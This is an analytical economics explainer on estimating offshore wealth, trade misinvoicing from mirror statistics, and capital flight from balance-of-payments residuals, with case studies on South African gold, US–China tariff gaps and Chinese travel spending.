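Other records suggest that the country estimates can be badly wrong. Foreign banks' reports to the American tax authority put Americans' financial assets in offshore centres at 9% of GDP in 2018, compared with an estimate of 7%. Argentines declared assets worth nearly 15% of GDP in a 2016 tax amnesty, while the estimate was 6%. The amnesty figure may include whole companies, which the estimate excludes. Argentines also make heavy use of Uruguay and the British Virgin Islands, which don't report deposits to the BIS. The global total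 is more reliable than the country estimates because it doesn't depend on guessing who owns a shell company.

### How firm is the total?

The total is still sensitive to the corrections. Milesi-Ferretti, who maintains the External Wealth of Nations, calculated a gap of $2.8 trillion for shares and fund units in 2022. Faye and colleagues got $5 trillion for the same assets and year, mainly because they estimated larger liabilities, including an extra $1.3 trillion in the Cayman Islands. They estimated all offshore wealth in 2022 at about $11.5 trillion. Substituting Milesi-Ferretti's gap would reduce that to roughly $9 trillion.

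The Cayman Islands accounted for 45% of the gap in 2023, up from 33% in 2020. Almost half of the securities estimate therefore depends on the place with the poorest official data, which is also where Zucman's original explanation was least certain.

Zucman calculated that if Americans owned 20% of the missing securities, the net foreign debt of the United States would average 12% of GDP in 2001–2008 instead of 18%. In *Zucman on tax evasion and the U.S. trade deficit*, John Benedetto (2016), a US International Trade Commission economist writing in a personal capacity, replied that a country with a third less debt should also have run smaller deficits with the rest of the world, which would mean the United States had exported much more than it recorded. But US export figures were usually higher than the import figures of its main trading partners. Even if goods exports had been 10% higher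 than recorded, the deficit would not have shrunk enough in any year before 2009.

This is a good objection to reassigning so much of the wealth to Americans without changing anything else in the accounts. It does little to weaken the estimate of the global total, and Benedetto concedes that Zucman may be right about the scale of evasion. Zucman's estimate of offshore wealth also did not rely on under-recorded exports, which he had mentioned while discussing a separate puzzle, the world's apparent trade surplus with itself.

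Benedetto's other argument, which bears more directly on the method, is that governments may hide assets too. China has reportedly held American government bonds through accounts in Britain and Belgium. The correction for China deals with much of this because it starts from the country's total reserves, wherever China keeps them. Other state holdings are harder to exclude. In the data appendix to the journal version, *The Missing Wealth of Nations* (2013), Zucman acknowledges that recorded assets for 2007 were probably about $75 billion too low because they left out Singapore's sovereign wealth funds. Zucman also chose not to separate out what oil exporters held through offshore banks, and thought these countries owned about a tenth of the total. Faye and colleagues do not discuss Benedetto's paper.

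### Offshore is no longer the same as hidden

Estimates cited by Faye and colleagues suggest that in 2007 and 2008, owners failed to report 90% to 95% of offshore wealth to their tax authorities. Economists could reasonably treat nearly all of it as untaxed then, but not after 2017, when countries began to exchange bank data automatically under the Common Reporting Standard. A bank in a participating country must identify customers who live abroad and report their balances and income to its own authorities, which pass the information to the customers' home countries. More than 100 jurisdictions now take part. The United States does not, but it has a separate system that requires foreign banks to report on American customers.

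Danish data, which Faye and colleagues cite from an earlier study, suggest that only 17% of the foreign financial wealth of Danish residents is still hidden from the tax authority. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, the latest version of that study, match about 650,000 bank reports a year to Danish tax records and to data on money transfers. They estimate what happened to the wealth that would have stayed hidden without the exchange:

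- Owners brought about 40% of it back to Denmark.
- They now declare another 20%.
- They still don't declare a further 10%, but the tax authority can see it and could collect the tax through audits.
- The tax authority still cannot see the remaining 30%.

The authors add the first three groups and conclude that the offshore tax gap, the unpaid tax on offshore wealth, fell by about 70%. Until the authority carries out the audits, 60% would be the more cautious figure. The 30% is consistent with the 17% because it is a share only of wealth that would otherwise have been hidden, whereas the 17% is a share of everything Danes hold abroad, including accounts their owners had always declared.

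The reporting is incomplete even in Denmark. When Danes moved money to or from their own accounts abroad, the foreign bank had failed to send a report in close to 30% of cases. The EU Tax Observatory's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026), a review of the standard's first decade, finds that people can still get around the rules.

It is unclear how far the Danish results apply elsewhere. The same banks send reports in the same format to many other countries, and Boas, Johannesen and colleagues note that studies in France, South Africa and Colombia have also found large improvements. But *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange*, from the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation, warns that developing countries may gain less if their tax authorities struggle to process the reports.

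The exchanged data also make it possible to check the global estimate, although the two totals are not directly comparable. For 2022, countries exchanged information on 123 million accounts worth almost €12 trillion, close to the $11.5 trillion estimated from the gap. Boas, Collin and colleagues (2025) show in *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS* that the exchanged total includes ordinary accounts that people opened while studying or working abroad, often in countries that are not financial centres. The total also counts some money twice, because a bank sends one report for each owner of a joint account, so a balance of 100 shared by two spouses can appear as 200.

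A fairer comparison uses only household accounts in financial centres, and just five countries supplied suitable data. In these countries, reported wealth was at least 30% below the estimates. Banks may be failing to report some accounts, or the estimates may be too high, and the comparison can't show which.

Global offshore wealth has not fallen relative to GDP, even though Danes brought home so much of their money. Faye and colleagues suggest that most owners now have motives other than tax evasion, or that the exchange of information is still patchy. Some depositors also moved their money to the United States. The gap does not directly measure how much wealth is hidden from tax authorities. If a French resident declares every dividend from shares in a Swiss account, the tax office knows about the shares, but they remain in the gap because a survey of French banks does not cover them.

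Tax authorities now hold data that could replace much of this guesswork, but few publish even the totals. When Boas, Collin and colleagues asked 34 countries for aggregate figures, 19 either did not reply or refused, citing confidentiality.

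## Trade misinvoicing inferred from two countries' records

Trade misinvoicing is the deliberate misstatement of a shipment's price, quantity or type. Economists look for it by comparing the exporting and importing countries' records of the same trade, known as mirror statistics, which differ if a trader lies to only one customs service.

The economist Jagdish Bhagwati made the first estimate of this kind for a developing country in 1964. According to Qureshi and Mahmood, he compared Turkey's trade figures with those of its partners and attributed the differences to traders using false invoices to move capital. The comparison can't show which country's record is false. Economists who study poorer countries have usually trusted the richer partner's figures because they consider its customs service more transparent and accountable.

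### What traders gain by lying

The usual formula is:

gap = recorded imports − recorded exports × (1 + f)

Exporting countries value goods as they leave, while most importing countries add the cost of transporting and insuring them. The term f adjusts for that cost, so the gap should be zero if both traders report honestly. Each type of misreporting shifts the gap in a predictable direction.

| What the trader does | Common reasons | Sign of the gap |
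|---|---|---|
| Understates exports | To escape an export tax or ban, or to leave part of the payment abroad | Positive |
| Overstates exports | To claim subsidies or tax refunds, or to bring hidden money home | Negative |
| Overstates imports | To obtain rationed foreign currency, or to reduce taxable profit | Positive |
| Understates imports | To pay less tariff and value-added tax (VAT) | Negative |

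In the early 1980s, Turkey began to reward exporters with tax rebates and cheap credit. *Trade Misinvoicing in Developing Countries* (Nitsch, 2017) cites research showing that exporters responded by inflating their invoices and sometimes by declaring exports that never took place.

The sign of the gap doesn't identify the motive, however. Madagascar charges no tariff or VAT on fertiliser, books and some cereals, and its recorded imports of these goods are well above its partners' recorded exports. The research that Nitsch cites found that importers were declaring taxed goods as untaxed ones, but an economist looking for capital flight would read the same gap as money leaving the country. Sen Gupta (2011) also points out that a country's total import gap combines firms that overstate imports with firms that understate them, so a total near zero is compatible with a great deal of fraud.

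### The freight allowance

Few countries publish the cost of freight and insurance for each shipment, so economists often assume it is the same percentage of the goods' value for all trade. Suppose a country records $50 billion of exports to a partner, and the partner records $54 billion of imports from that country.

| Assumed freight and insurance | Exports after scaling | Gap | Apparent meaning |
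|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $52.5 billion | +$1.5 billion | Exporters are hiding money abroad |
| 8% | $54.0 billion | 0 | No misinvoicing |
| 10% | $55.0 billion | −$1.0 billion | Exporters are inflating their sales |

The true percentage varies with the goods and the distance, since it costs far more to ship a dollar's worth of gravel than a dollar's worth of watches. Global Financial Integrity (GFI), the Washington research group behind the best-known estimates, has used 10%. In a reply to critics, GFI's Raymond Baker wrote that 5% and 15% gave much the same totals (Baker 2016, *Magnitudes versus Methodologies?*). This can be true even if some countries' gaps change sign. A higher allowance lowers the positive gaps and enlarges the negative ones, so the two effects partly offset each other in a total that counts both as misinvoicing.

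### Gaps without fraud

Honest traders and careful statisticians can also produce large gaps:

- Re-exports. Much of China's trade passes through Hong Kong, and the country at either end may name Hong Kong as its partner. Nitsch cites an estimate that allowing for this reduces measured misinvoicing by Chinese traders to about a quarter.
- Paper destinations. From 2008 to 2011 Zambia's records showed more than half of its exports going to Switzerland, but Swiss records showed imports from Zambia about 6,000 times smaller. The multinationals that handled Zambia's copper had their headquarters in Switzerland, and the copper itself went elsewhere.
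- Timing. A ship that leaves in December and docks in January puts the same cargo in two different years.
- Classification. If customs officers at each end file a shipment under different headings, it creates two gaps, one in each category.
- Confidential trade. A statistical office may withhold the figures for a product that only one or two firms trade, while its partner publishes them.

### Missing imports in China

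In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2003; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2004), Fisman and Wei tested whether more imports were missing from China's records when China taxed the goods more heavily. This let them use the gap between the two countries' records without relying on its overall size.

They compared Hong Kong's exports to China with China's imports from Hong Kong in 1998, a year in which a single Chinese tariff schedule applied throughout. The data divide trade finely enough to separate computer-controlled milling machines from ordinary ones. Of 5,113 product categories, more than half lacked figures from one or both sides. Fisman and Wei also dropped products without a uniform tax rate and those that Hong Kong almost entirely re-exported from elsewhere, which left 1,663. For each product they calculated:

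gap = log(Hong Kong's exports) − log(China's imports)

This reverses the order of the earlier formula, so a larger gap means more missing imports. They then estimated how the gap varied with the tax rate, meaning the tariff plus VAT:

gap = a + b × tax rate

The estimate of b was 2.93, with a standard error of 0.74, so each extra percentage point of tax was associated with a gap about 3% wider. Evasion was concentrated among goods taxed at more than 34%, and the average rate was 36%.

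Some of the evasion was relabelling. China charged a 35% tariff on some ordinary milling machines and 26.7% on computer-controlled ones, so an importer could save money by declaring an ordinary machine as computer-controlled. To test for this, Fisman and Wei added the average tax on similar products to the equation. For a given tax on a product, more imports went missing when the tax on similar products was lower.

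The gap in physical quantities had no clear relation to a product's own tax rate alone. When the equation also included the tax on similar goods, the coefficients were 8.37 for the product's own tax and −7.93 for the tax on similar goods. Because these nearly cancel, raising both taxes together would hardly change the missing quantity, while raising only one would change it a lot. Importers hiding whole shipments would have reason to hide more of them in either case, whereas importers relabelling goods would gain only from a difference between the two rates. Fisman and Wei conclude that importers relabelled goods and understated their value, but they found no evidence that importers understated total quantities.

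Furniture shows the same pattern over time. In 1996, within narrow groups of furniture, the highest and lowest tax rates differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed items. After China made the rates uniform in 1997, that difference fell to about 3%. Across all products, changes in tax between 1997 and 1998 were also associated with changes in the gap, although the estimate was smaller, at 1.71. Among goods wholly exempt from tariffs, where misreporting saved little, Fisman and Wei found no effect of the tax rate.

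Adding up the gaps would have revealed much less, because two reasonable summaries of the same data give opposite signs. The average gap across products was −0.12, which suggests that nothing was missing, but in total value, China's recorded imports in the sample were about 14% below Hong Kong's direct exports. Fisman and Wei attribute the negative average to Chinese customs officers who recorded goods passing through Hong Kong as Hong Kong's own. Such errors change a in the equation, as does any freight cost that is the same percentage for every product. They distort b only if they vary with the tax rate, and Fisman and Wei saw no reason to expect this, because China taxed direct and indirect imports alike.

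This makes the link with tax rates much stronger evidence of evasion than a total gap is. An innocent explanation would require an error that is larger for highly taxed goods, is smaller when similar goods are also highly taxed, and shrinks when the government equalises the rates. But the method estimates how evasion responds to tax, and it gives little information about how much evasion would occur whatever the tax rate. Tax also explained only 2% of the variation in gaps across products, so a large gap for one product is poor evidence against its importers.

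Fisman and Wei also suggested that China's average tax on imports was so high that raising it would reduce revenue. If b is 3 and the true volume of trade stays the same, revenue peaks at a tax rate of 1/3, just below the average of 36%. Given the standard error, however, b could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 4.4, which would put the peak anywhere from 68% down to 23%. The evidence for this claim is therefore much weaker than the evidence that taxes lead to evasion.

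They later applied the same reasoning to antiquities, as Nitsch recounts. Many countries ban the export of cultural objects without a permit. The importing country charges no tariff and may confiscate misdeclared objects, so only the exporter has much reason to lie. The gaps between the two countries' records were larger for more corrupt exporting countries, especially those rich in artefacts.

### A trillion dollars a year

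GFI adds up the gaps across countries. Baker put illicit outflows from 150 developing and emerging economies at $1 trillion in 2013, a figure that combines misinvoicing with errors in the balance of payments. For 2014 the group gave ranges instead, with $620 billion to $970 billion flowing out and $1.4 trillion to $2.5 trillion flowing in, according to Clough's *New Study*. Its later reports cover only gaps in trade records. The 2018 total for 134 developing countries was $1.6 trillion, of which $835 billion was in trade with advanced economies, according to Financial Nigeria's *New report identifies $1.6 trillion in trade misinvoicing*. The group's figure for 2022 is $1.69 trillion for developing Asia alone. Because the method and coverage changed, these figures do not form a series.

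Volker Nitsch, an economist at the Technical University of Darmstadt, has been the most persistent critic. *Trillion Dollar Estimate* (Nitsch 2016) concludes that the results have "no substantive meaning". One of his reasons is that the country figures changed greatly when GFI, for some countries, switched from comparing their trade with that of the whole world to comparing it with each partner's separately. *Trade Misinvoicing* (Nitsch 2016) compares the old and new estimates for 2009. Russia's rose from $6.9 billion to $123.1 billion, while China's fell from $294.7 billion to $98.5 billion, partly because GFI also began to correct for Hong Kong. The worldwide total stayed near $1 trillion because the increases offset the fall in China's figure.

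Nitsch also describes how comparing partners one by one can show an illicit outflow where none occurred. Suppose an exporter sends a container worth 100 to Antwerp before anyone has decided where in Europe to sell the goods. The exporting country records 100 of exports to Belgium. The goods go on to Germany, which records 100 of imports from the exporting country, and Belgium records nothing. Ignoring freight, the gap is −100 with Belgium and +100 with Germany. The two gaps correctly cancel when the country's trade is compared with the world as a whole, but a method that counts only positive gaps as outflows would count 100 as illicit. In its 2026 work on developing Europe, Global Financial Integrity adds the absolute differences between partners, so this shipment would contribute 200 to its total.

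Baker replies that there is "no concept of net crime", and that an illicit inflow does not compensate a country harmed by an illicit outflow. That is a fair answer when both gaps come from fraud, but in the Antwerp example neither does. Baker also argues that the estimates leave a lot out, including smuggled cash, misinvoiced services and cases in which buyer and seller agree on the same false invoice. These omissions are real, but they don't show that the published totals are too low, because the gaps in those totals that have innocent causes could be larger than the missing fraud.

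His last argument is that governments would adopt the same policies whether the true outflow were $500 billion or $1.5 trillion. That may be true of a general commitment to act, but a customs service with a limited number of inspectors still has to choose which goods and trading partners to examine, and a method that can multiply Russia's figure by 18 is a poor guide to that choice.

Global Financial Integrity now describes its results more cautiously in some reports than in others, even among those published in 2026. *Trade-Related Illicit Financial Flows in Developing Asia (2013–2022)* calls the gaps "risk indicators" and lists innocent causes for them, but *Trade-Related Illicit Financial Flows in Africa, 2013-2022* describes vast sums as "illicitly drained" from the continent.

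### South Africa's missing gold

In July 2016 UNCTAD published a study of commodity exports from five developing countries. According to tralac's *A review of the UNCTAD report on trade misinvoicing*, the study estimated that South African gold exports were under-invoiced by $78.2 billion between 2000 and 2014, or 67% of gold exports. The study also stated that "virtually all" of South Africa's gold left the country unreported, which amounted to accusing its mining companies of smuggling.

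The Chamber of Mines, the mining industry's association, commissioned a review from the consultancy Eunomix. According to the Center for Global Development's summary, the review mainly found that South Africa had recorded gold exports as money, while its partners had classified the same gold differently. Suppose a partner reports 100 of gold imports from South Africa, and South Africa has recorded the matching 100 under money. A researcher who looks up South Africa's gold exports to that partner finds nothing, so the formula gives a gap of 100 even though the gold is in South Africa's accounts.

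Eunomix was working for an interested party, but its explanation has other support. Nitsch describes a related legacy rule under which South Africa's trade statistics treated gold as if it were a partner country, which hid where the gold went. The size of the gap should also have raised doubts. Smugglers have reason to hide some of their trade, but a country whose recorded exports of its best-known product are close to zero has more probably recorded them elsewhere.

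In December 2016, UNCTAD issued a revised version of the study, *Trade Misinvoicing in Primary Commodities in Developing Countries* (2016), explaining that new information had come to light, including from South Africa. tralac's *Chamber of Mines releases final independent report on trade misinvoicing* reports that the Chamber thought the fundamentals were unchanged and called for UNCTAD to withdraw the study. The Eunomix explanation covers most of the gold discrepancy, so some misinvoicing remains possible.

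The case is still relevant to newer figures. GFI's 2026 report puts South Africa's gaps for 2013–2022 at $478 billion, or 42% of the total for sub-Saharan Africa, and allAfrica described the sum as "massive undeclared or mispriced transactions". Readers need to know how GFI treated gold before they use that figure.

### The United Nations indicator

The UN's Sustainable Development Goals call for a significant reduction in illicit financial flows by 2030, and the indicator for that target is their total value. UN guidelines offer national statisticians two methods for measuring misinvoicing. In one, a refined version of the partner comparison, they correct for known differences in recording before treating a gap as suspicious.

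The other method is a price filter, which needs only one country's customs files. Statisticians calculate the price per unit in each declaration and flag prices outside the normal range. If rice normally costs between $350 and $600 a tonne and an importer declares 1,000 tonnes at $900 a tonne, the filter counts $300,000 as suspect. Nitsch identifies several weaknesses. The limits of the range are arbitrary, and narrowing them automatically raises the estimate of misinvoicing. The filter also misses traders who falsify the weight as well as the value to keep the price per unit normal. High-quality goods can also look overpriced when they share a category with cheap ones.

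UNCTAD and the UN Economic Commission for Africa coordinated trials of the indicator in 11 African countries between 2018 and 2022, and a parallel project covered four countries in Latin America. Leaving the work to national offices helps because they know their own conventions and can see individual declarations, which outside researchers rarely can. South Africa and Zambia both took part, and their statisticians would be less likely than outsiders to mistake the gold or the Swiss copper for fraud.

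### American and Chinese records under the tariffs

For years the United States recorded more imports from China than China recorded as exports to the United States, largely because Chinese records missed goods that travelled through Hong Kong. The gap shrank after the American tariffs of 2018, and in 2020 China's figure was the larger one. Clark and Wong (2021) investigated the shift for the Federal Reserve in *Did the U.S. Bilateral Goods Deficit With China Increase or Decrease*.

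The average US tariff on Chinese goods had risen from about 3% to a peak of 17.5%, which gave importers a reason to understate their purchases. At the same time, China had increased its VAT refunds to exporters, which gave them less reason to understate their sales and more reason to overstate them. Both changes lower reported US imports relative to reported Chinese exports.

Clark and Wong separated the effects of American tariffs and Chinese tax refunds by looking at each country's trade with other partners. A change in Chinese refunds should affect the gaps between China's records and those of every partner, while tariffs on China alone should leave America's gaps with the rest of the world mostly unchanged. They found both patterns. They then compared products before and after the policy changes. Compared with goods that neither policy affected, the American figure in 2019 and 2020 fell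 relative to the Chinese one by about 17% for goods that faced the new tariffs and by 13% for goods with only the larger tax refund.

From these estimates they divided the $88 billion shift into $55 billion of tariff evasion, $12 billion from the Chinese tax changes and about $20 billion from other causes. They estimated the lost tariff revenue at $10 billion a year. The split is less certain than it looks, because goods subject to both policies showed a fall of only 10%, when two incentives pushing in the same direction should have produced a larger fall than either alone.

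Duty-free parcels later became an important legal cause of the gap between the two countries' records. Since 2016 Americans had been able to import parcels worth up to $800 without paying duty. US import statistics leave these parcels out, while Chinese export statistics include at least some of them. In 2024 the United States recorded $439 billion of imports from China, and China recorded $524 billion of exports to the United States. In *U.S. Imports from China Have Fallen by Less Than U.S. Data Indicate* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, Clark estimates that US data missed more than $100 billion of imports. Parcels may have accounted for at least $50 billion of that, so about half of what looked like tariff fraud may have been legal online shopping.

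The size of the shift also depends on the pre-2018 average used as the starting point. Clark calculates that the gap had moved $158 billion from that average by 2024, which implies an average of about +$73 billion. In a different chart in the same post, based on IMF data, the average is +$17 billion, which would reduce the shift to about $100 billion.

The gap widened by another $25 billion in 2025, when the tariffs that importers actually paid on dutiable Chinese goods averaged 34%. Liberty Street Economics' *In What Ways Has U.S. Trade with China Changed?* (2026) also finds a smaller gap in the opposite direction with Vietnam, with American records now showing more imports than Vietnam reports as exports. We would expect this if some importers declared Chinese goods as Vietnamese to pay a lower tariff. The Deep Dive's *$112 Billion in Chinese Goods Slipped Past Trump’s Tariffs Last Year*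 (2026) attributes the whole 2025 discrepancy to tariff evasion, on about a quarter of Chinese shipments. This ignores the other known causes and assumes that honest records would match exactly, which they did not before the tariffs.

Comparisons for individual industries need the same caution. The US International Trade Commission found that since 2020 China had recorded more car-parts exports to the United States than the United States had recorded as imports from China, and that the discrepancy coincided with the tariffs. But it also found that large discrepancies between trading partners were becoming more common worldwide.

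US and Chinese trade figures appear soon enough to influence policy while the tariffs are still in force. The data in GFI's 2026 reports end in 2022, whereas the New York Fed had analysed the 2025 gap by early May 2026. That June the US Trade Representative cited a 46% fall in the March goods deficit with China as evidence that the tariffs were working. *Don't Be Misled by the Falling Value of Chinese Imports* (2026), by the advocacy group Coalition for Prosperous America, replies that importers had declared lower values for their goods. Lower declared values could also reflect real price cuts or smaller shipments. Comparing them with Chinese export records for the same products, as Clark and Wong did for the earlier tariffs, would help separate these explanations.

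## Capital flight inferred from balance-of-payments residuals

Money can leave a country without a falsified invoice, as when a company borrows abroad and keeps part of the loan in a foreign account, or a family moves its savings out before a devaluation. Economists call such movements capital flight, though they disagree about which outflows count. To estimate it, they usually start with the foreign money that came into a country, subtract the uses they can find in official records, and assume that residents moved the rest abroad.

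Interest in the method grew in the 1980s, when several Latin American countries owed foreign banks more than they could pay and their residents seemed to have sent much of the borrowed money abroad. Bankers cited these outflows as a reason to lend less. Cumby and Levich (1987), in *On the Definition and Magnitude of Recent Capital Flight*, calculated the main measures from the same data and found that, for some countries, one measure showed money leaving while another showed it coming in.

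### Three measures of one invented country

Suppose a country's foreign debt rises by 120 in a year and foreign companies invest a net 20 there, so it has received 140. It uses 40 to pay for a current account deficit, and its central bank adds 30 to its reserves. The World Bank's measure, usually called the residual, is what remains:

residual = increase in external debt + net direct investment − current account deficit − increase in reserves = 120 + 20 − 40 − 30 = 70

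The other two measures need more detail from the balance of payments. In this table, inflows are positive and outflows negative.

| Entry | Amount |
|---|---|
| Current account | −40 |
| Net direct investment | +20 |
| Recorded borrowing | +100 |
| Residents' purchases of short-term foreign assets | −20 |
| Residents' purchases of long-term foreign assets | −10 |
| Increase in reserves | −30 |
| Net errors and omissions | −20 |

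The balance of payments shows 100 of new borrowing, while the World Bank's separately collected debt figures show 120. Several countries had gaps like this in the 1980s.

The "hot money" measure, which the economist John Cuddington used in 1986, adds the unrecorded outflow to the recorded short-term outflow (20 + 20 = 40). Cuddington wanted to isolate funds that move quickly when risks or returns change. Cumby and Levich object that someone who expects a devaluation can just as well buy long-term American government bonds, which are easy to sell.

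Michael Dooley's measure, also from 1986, covers foreign assets that yield no recorded income. Dooley starts with everything that residents appear to have acquired abroad. In this example the total is 70, made up of 30 of recorded purchases, 20 of errors and omissions, and the 20 of borrowing missing from the balance of payments. If residents report 2 of extra income from foreign assets and the market interest rate is 5%, that income implies assets of 2 / 0.05 = 40. The remaining 30 is capital flight.

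The three results are 70, 40 and 30. If a pension fund buys a ten-year foreign bond and reports the interest, the purchase counts in the residual but not in hot money or Dooley's measure. Savings that a family hides in a foreign bank without any statistician's knowledge count in all three.

According to *What does not get measured does not get done*, a guide from the anti-corruption research centre U4, the residual may be more robust than hot money because economists calculate it from data that each country supplies, whereas hot money is an unexplained leftover. This advantage is smaller than it sounds because the residual of 70 is the sum of the recorded purchases, the missing borrowing and the errors, so it includes any honest mistakes in the errors.

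### The measures applied to Argentina

Cumby and Levich give annual figures for Argentina, with Dooley's own estimates beside theirs. The table shows outflows in billions of dollars, and a negative number means money returned. The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| | Residual | Hot money | Dooley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1979 | 3.1 | −1.7 | 4.7 |
| 1980 | 5.0 | 2.3 | −0.9 |
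| 1981 | 5.8 | 8.7 | 6.2 |
| 1982 | 8.5 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| Total | 24.2 | 16.0 | 21.7 |

Over five years, the residual and Dooley's measure are fairly close. Claessens and Naude, in *Recent estimates of capital flight*, explain that the two share the same balance-of-payments identities, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. In single years they can contradict each other. For 1980, the residual shows $5.0 billion leaving Argentina, while Dooley's measure shows $0.9 billion returning.

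The choice of debt data can matter as much as the formula. For the Philippines in 1976–82, the economist Susanne Erbe reported a residual of −$3.0 billion. Cumby and Levich applied the same formula to World Bank debt figures instead of Erbe's OECD figures and got +$7.0 billion.

Estimates also depend on what counts as flight. William Cline argued that earnings from tourism and border trade, and interest that residents reinvest abroad, should not count because the authorities never controlled that money. Leaving them out cuts one version of the Mexican estimate for 1976–82 from $35.7 billion to $13.7 billion. Cumby and Levich would go further and treat all freely arranged legal outflows as normal, since a prudent saver in a small country has good reason to own foreign assets. They recommend choosing a definition to suit the question. The residual is relevant when asking how much money was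 unavailable for investment at home, and Dooley's measure is relevant when asking how much income the tax office cannot see.

Labels can hide the choice of formula. Global Financial Integrity's *The Adverse Economic Consequences of Capital Flight and Illicit Flows* uses a version of the hot money measure for "illicit" flows and the residual measure for all capital flight, and reports that "illicit" flows averaged about 56% of capital flight in 2001–2010. That percentage compares the results of two formulas and is not based on an examination of which transactions were illegal.

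### $2.7 trillion from Africa

The best-known estimates for Africa are by Ndikumana and Boyce. Their *New Estimates of Capital Flight from African Countries, 1970–2022* (2025) puts total capital flight from 30 countries over those years at $2.7 trillion in 2022 prices. The residual accounts for $2.0 trillion and net trade misinvoicing for $726 billion. Nigeria and South Africa make up 39% of the total.

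Ndikumana and Boyce correct the debt figures for changes that involved no movement of money. If a government owes €100 million and the euro rises from $1.00 to $1.20, its debt grows by $20 million without any new loan, and an uncorrected residual would overstate capital flight by $20 million. When creditors cancel $30 million of debt, the total falls as though the government had repaid it, so the residual would understate capital flight by $30 million. Unpaid interest can also increase a debt without any cash arriving. The 2025 edition adds a correction for countries that record debt forgiveness a second time, under "other investment" in the balance of payments.

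Ndikumana and Boyce then add misinvoicing, estimated from partner countries' trade records, because the residual misses money that exporters hide with false invoices. The adjustment can also reduce the total, because importers who understate their purchases to avoid tariffs still have to pay for the goods, which leaves less money for flight. In Egypt this lowers the estimate from $288 billion to $76 billion, but in South Africa misinvoicing accounts for $207 billion of the $422 billion total. They cite UNCTAD's 2016 study as evidence of misinvoiced gold, but do not discuss the dispute over how South Africa recorded that gold.

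Ndikumana and Boyce's formula may also count some borrowing twice. It includes both the increase in external debt and net "other investment", which consists largely of deposits and loans. Suppose a government borrows 100 from a foreign bank and puts it all into reserves. Debt, other investment and reserves each rise by 100, so the formula gives 100 of capital flight although no capital has left the country. Ndikumana and Boyce may remove such loans, but their description of the series mentions removing only debt forgiveness.

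Round trips also inflate cumulative estimates of capital flight. If $100 leaves a country secretly, returns disguised as foreign direct investment and leaves again the same way it first did, the cumulative total is $200, though only $100 is abroad.

The total is therefore a poor guide to what Africans now own abroad. Ndikumana and Boyce add interest at the US Treasury bill rate to estimate offshore wealth of $2.99 trillion at the end of 2022, and conclude that the 30 countries are net creditors to the rest of the world. Faye and colleagues estimate that offshore financial wealth for all countries was about $11.5 trillion that year. The African figure also includes property and valuables, but a quarter of the world total is hard to believe for countries with a combined GDP of about $2.75 trillion. Owners have probably spent or brought home much of the money, and some of it may never have left.

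The figures also don't support the claim that capital flight is still accelerating. It averaged $97 billion a year in both of the last two periods in Ndikumana and Boyce's chart. The last bar is much taller than the one before, at $778 billion against $483 billion, because it covers eight years instead of five. For the 1990s, estimates differ even on whether capital was leaving or returning. An older study, *Measuring capital flight*, estimates that residents of sub-Saharan Africa brought capital home from 1992 onwards, apart from a small outflow in 1995, whereas Ndikumana and Boyce show $75 billion leaving their 30 countries, some of them in North Africa, between 1995 and 1999.

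### Reading net errors and omissions

Some analysts look only at net errors and omissions, where a negative figure suggests that money left the country without being recorded. But if residents secretly move 50 abroad while migrant workers bring home 45 in unrecorded cash, the entry is only −5.

China's net errors and omissions were positive for most of the 2000s, suggesting unrecorded inflows, and negative after 2009, suggesting unrecorded outflows. Timing differences are unlikely to explain why the residual kept the same sign for so long in each period.

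Single quarters are much less reliable. The accounts that China's State Administration of Foreign Exchange published in September 2025 (SAFE 2025) imply errors of −178 billion yuan in the first quarter and +59 billion in the second. The next release implies +298 billion, or about $42 billion, in the third. An analyst who had taken the first quarter as a sign of capital flight would have had to abandon that view by the end of the year. The annual accounts (SAFE 2026) show errors of +$38.5 billion for 2025 and imply that the total for the first three quarters was revised from +179 billion yuan to +338 billion.

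SAFE also publishes the errors later than the rest of the accounts. Its preliminary figures for the second quarter of 2026 came out six weeks after the quarter ended, but they include the errors in the financial account, so the accounts balance by construction. SAFE usually publishes the separate figure about three months after the quarter ends. For the first quarter of 2026, it reported +$3.8 billion. Official data in Yicai's *国家外汇管理局：三季度我国经常账户顺差18722亿元* (2026), a Chinese business news report from November, imply about −$33 billion for the first half of the year, so the sign has probably changed again.

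### Investments recorded as tourism

In 2015 and 2016, China's growth was slowing, many people expected the yuan to fall, and net errors and omissions in the country's balance of payments were large and negative. In *China's Current Account*, a Federal Reserve paper, Wong (2017) found another hidden outflow that did not appear in these errors but was about as large as they were in 2014 and 2015.

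Suppose a visitor from mainland China buys a dollar life insurance policy in Hong Kong with a card from UnionPay, China's state-owned card network. The policy is a foreign investment and belongs in the financial account. But from 2014 SAFE used card data to estimate travel spending, so it counted the purchase as tourism. Both sides of the transaction are recorded, though one is under the wrong heading, so the purchase creates no discrepancy in the accounts. The residual also excludes it, because the supposed tourist spending reduces the recorded current account surplus.

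The travel figures looked odd because average spending per Chinese traveller rose from $1,300 in 2013 to $2,300 in 2015, while several popular destinations reported that Chinese visitors were spending less. *Strong Evidence That China's Tourism Deficit Is Overstated*, a comment on Wong's paper from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, adds that the fall in commodity prices in 2014 should have raised China's surplus more visibly than it did, since China is the world's largest commodity importer.

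Wong estimated what genuine tourists would have spent and subtracted it from the official figure. The table gives the excess in billions of dollars.

| Basis for genuine spending | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Average spending by all foreign visitors in each destination | 86 | 150 |
| The same, using surveys of Chinese visitors where available | 40 | 100 |
| Each destination's economic size and ties with China | 80 | 114 |
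| Number of Chinese travellers | 50 | 100 |
| Number of travellers, incomes and exchange rates | 100 | 140 |

The first row is probably too high, because many Chinese visitors to America, Australia, Britain and Canada are students, who spend far more than ordinary tourists. The new use of card data also complicates the comparison. Wong thinks the older method missed some genuine spending, so part of the jump in 2014 came from better counting.

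The strongest evidence is that the unexplained travel spending rose when growth slowed or the currency weakened, although people usually spend less on imports at such times. When growth was one percentage point lower, the unexplained spending was higher by 0.12% to 0.13% of GDP. Recorded investment outflows and the errors moved in the same direction. In March 2017 SAFE lowered its travel figures and moved some of the transactions to the financial account, which supports Wong's explanation, though not the exact amounts.

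### The dispute over China's goods surplus

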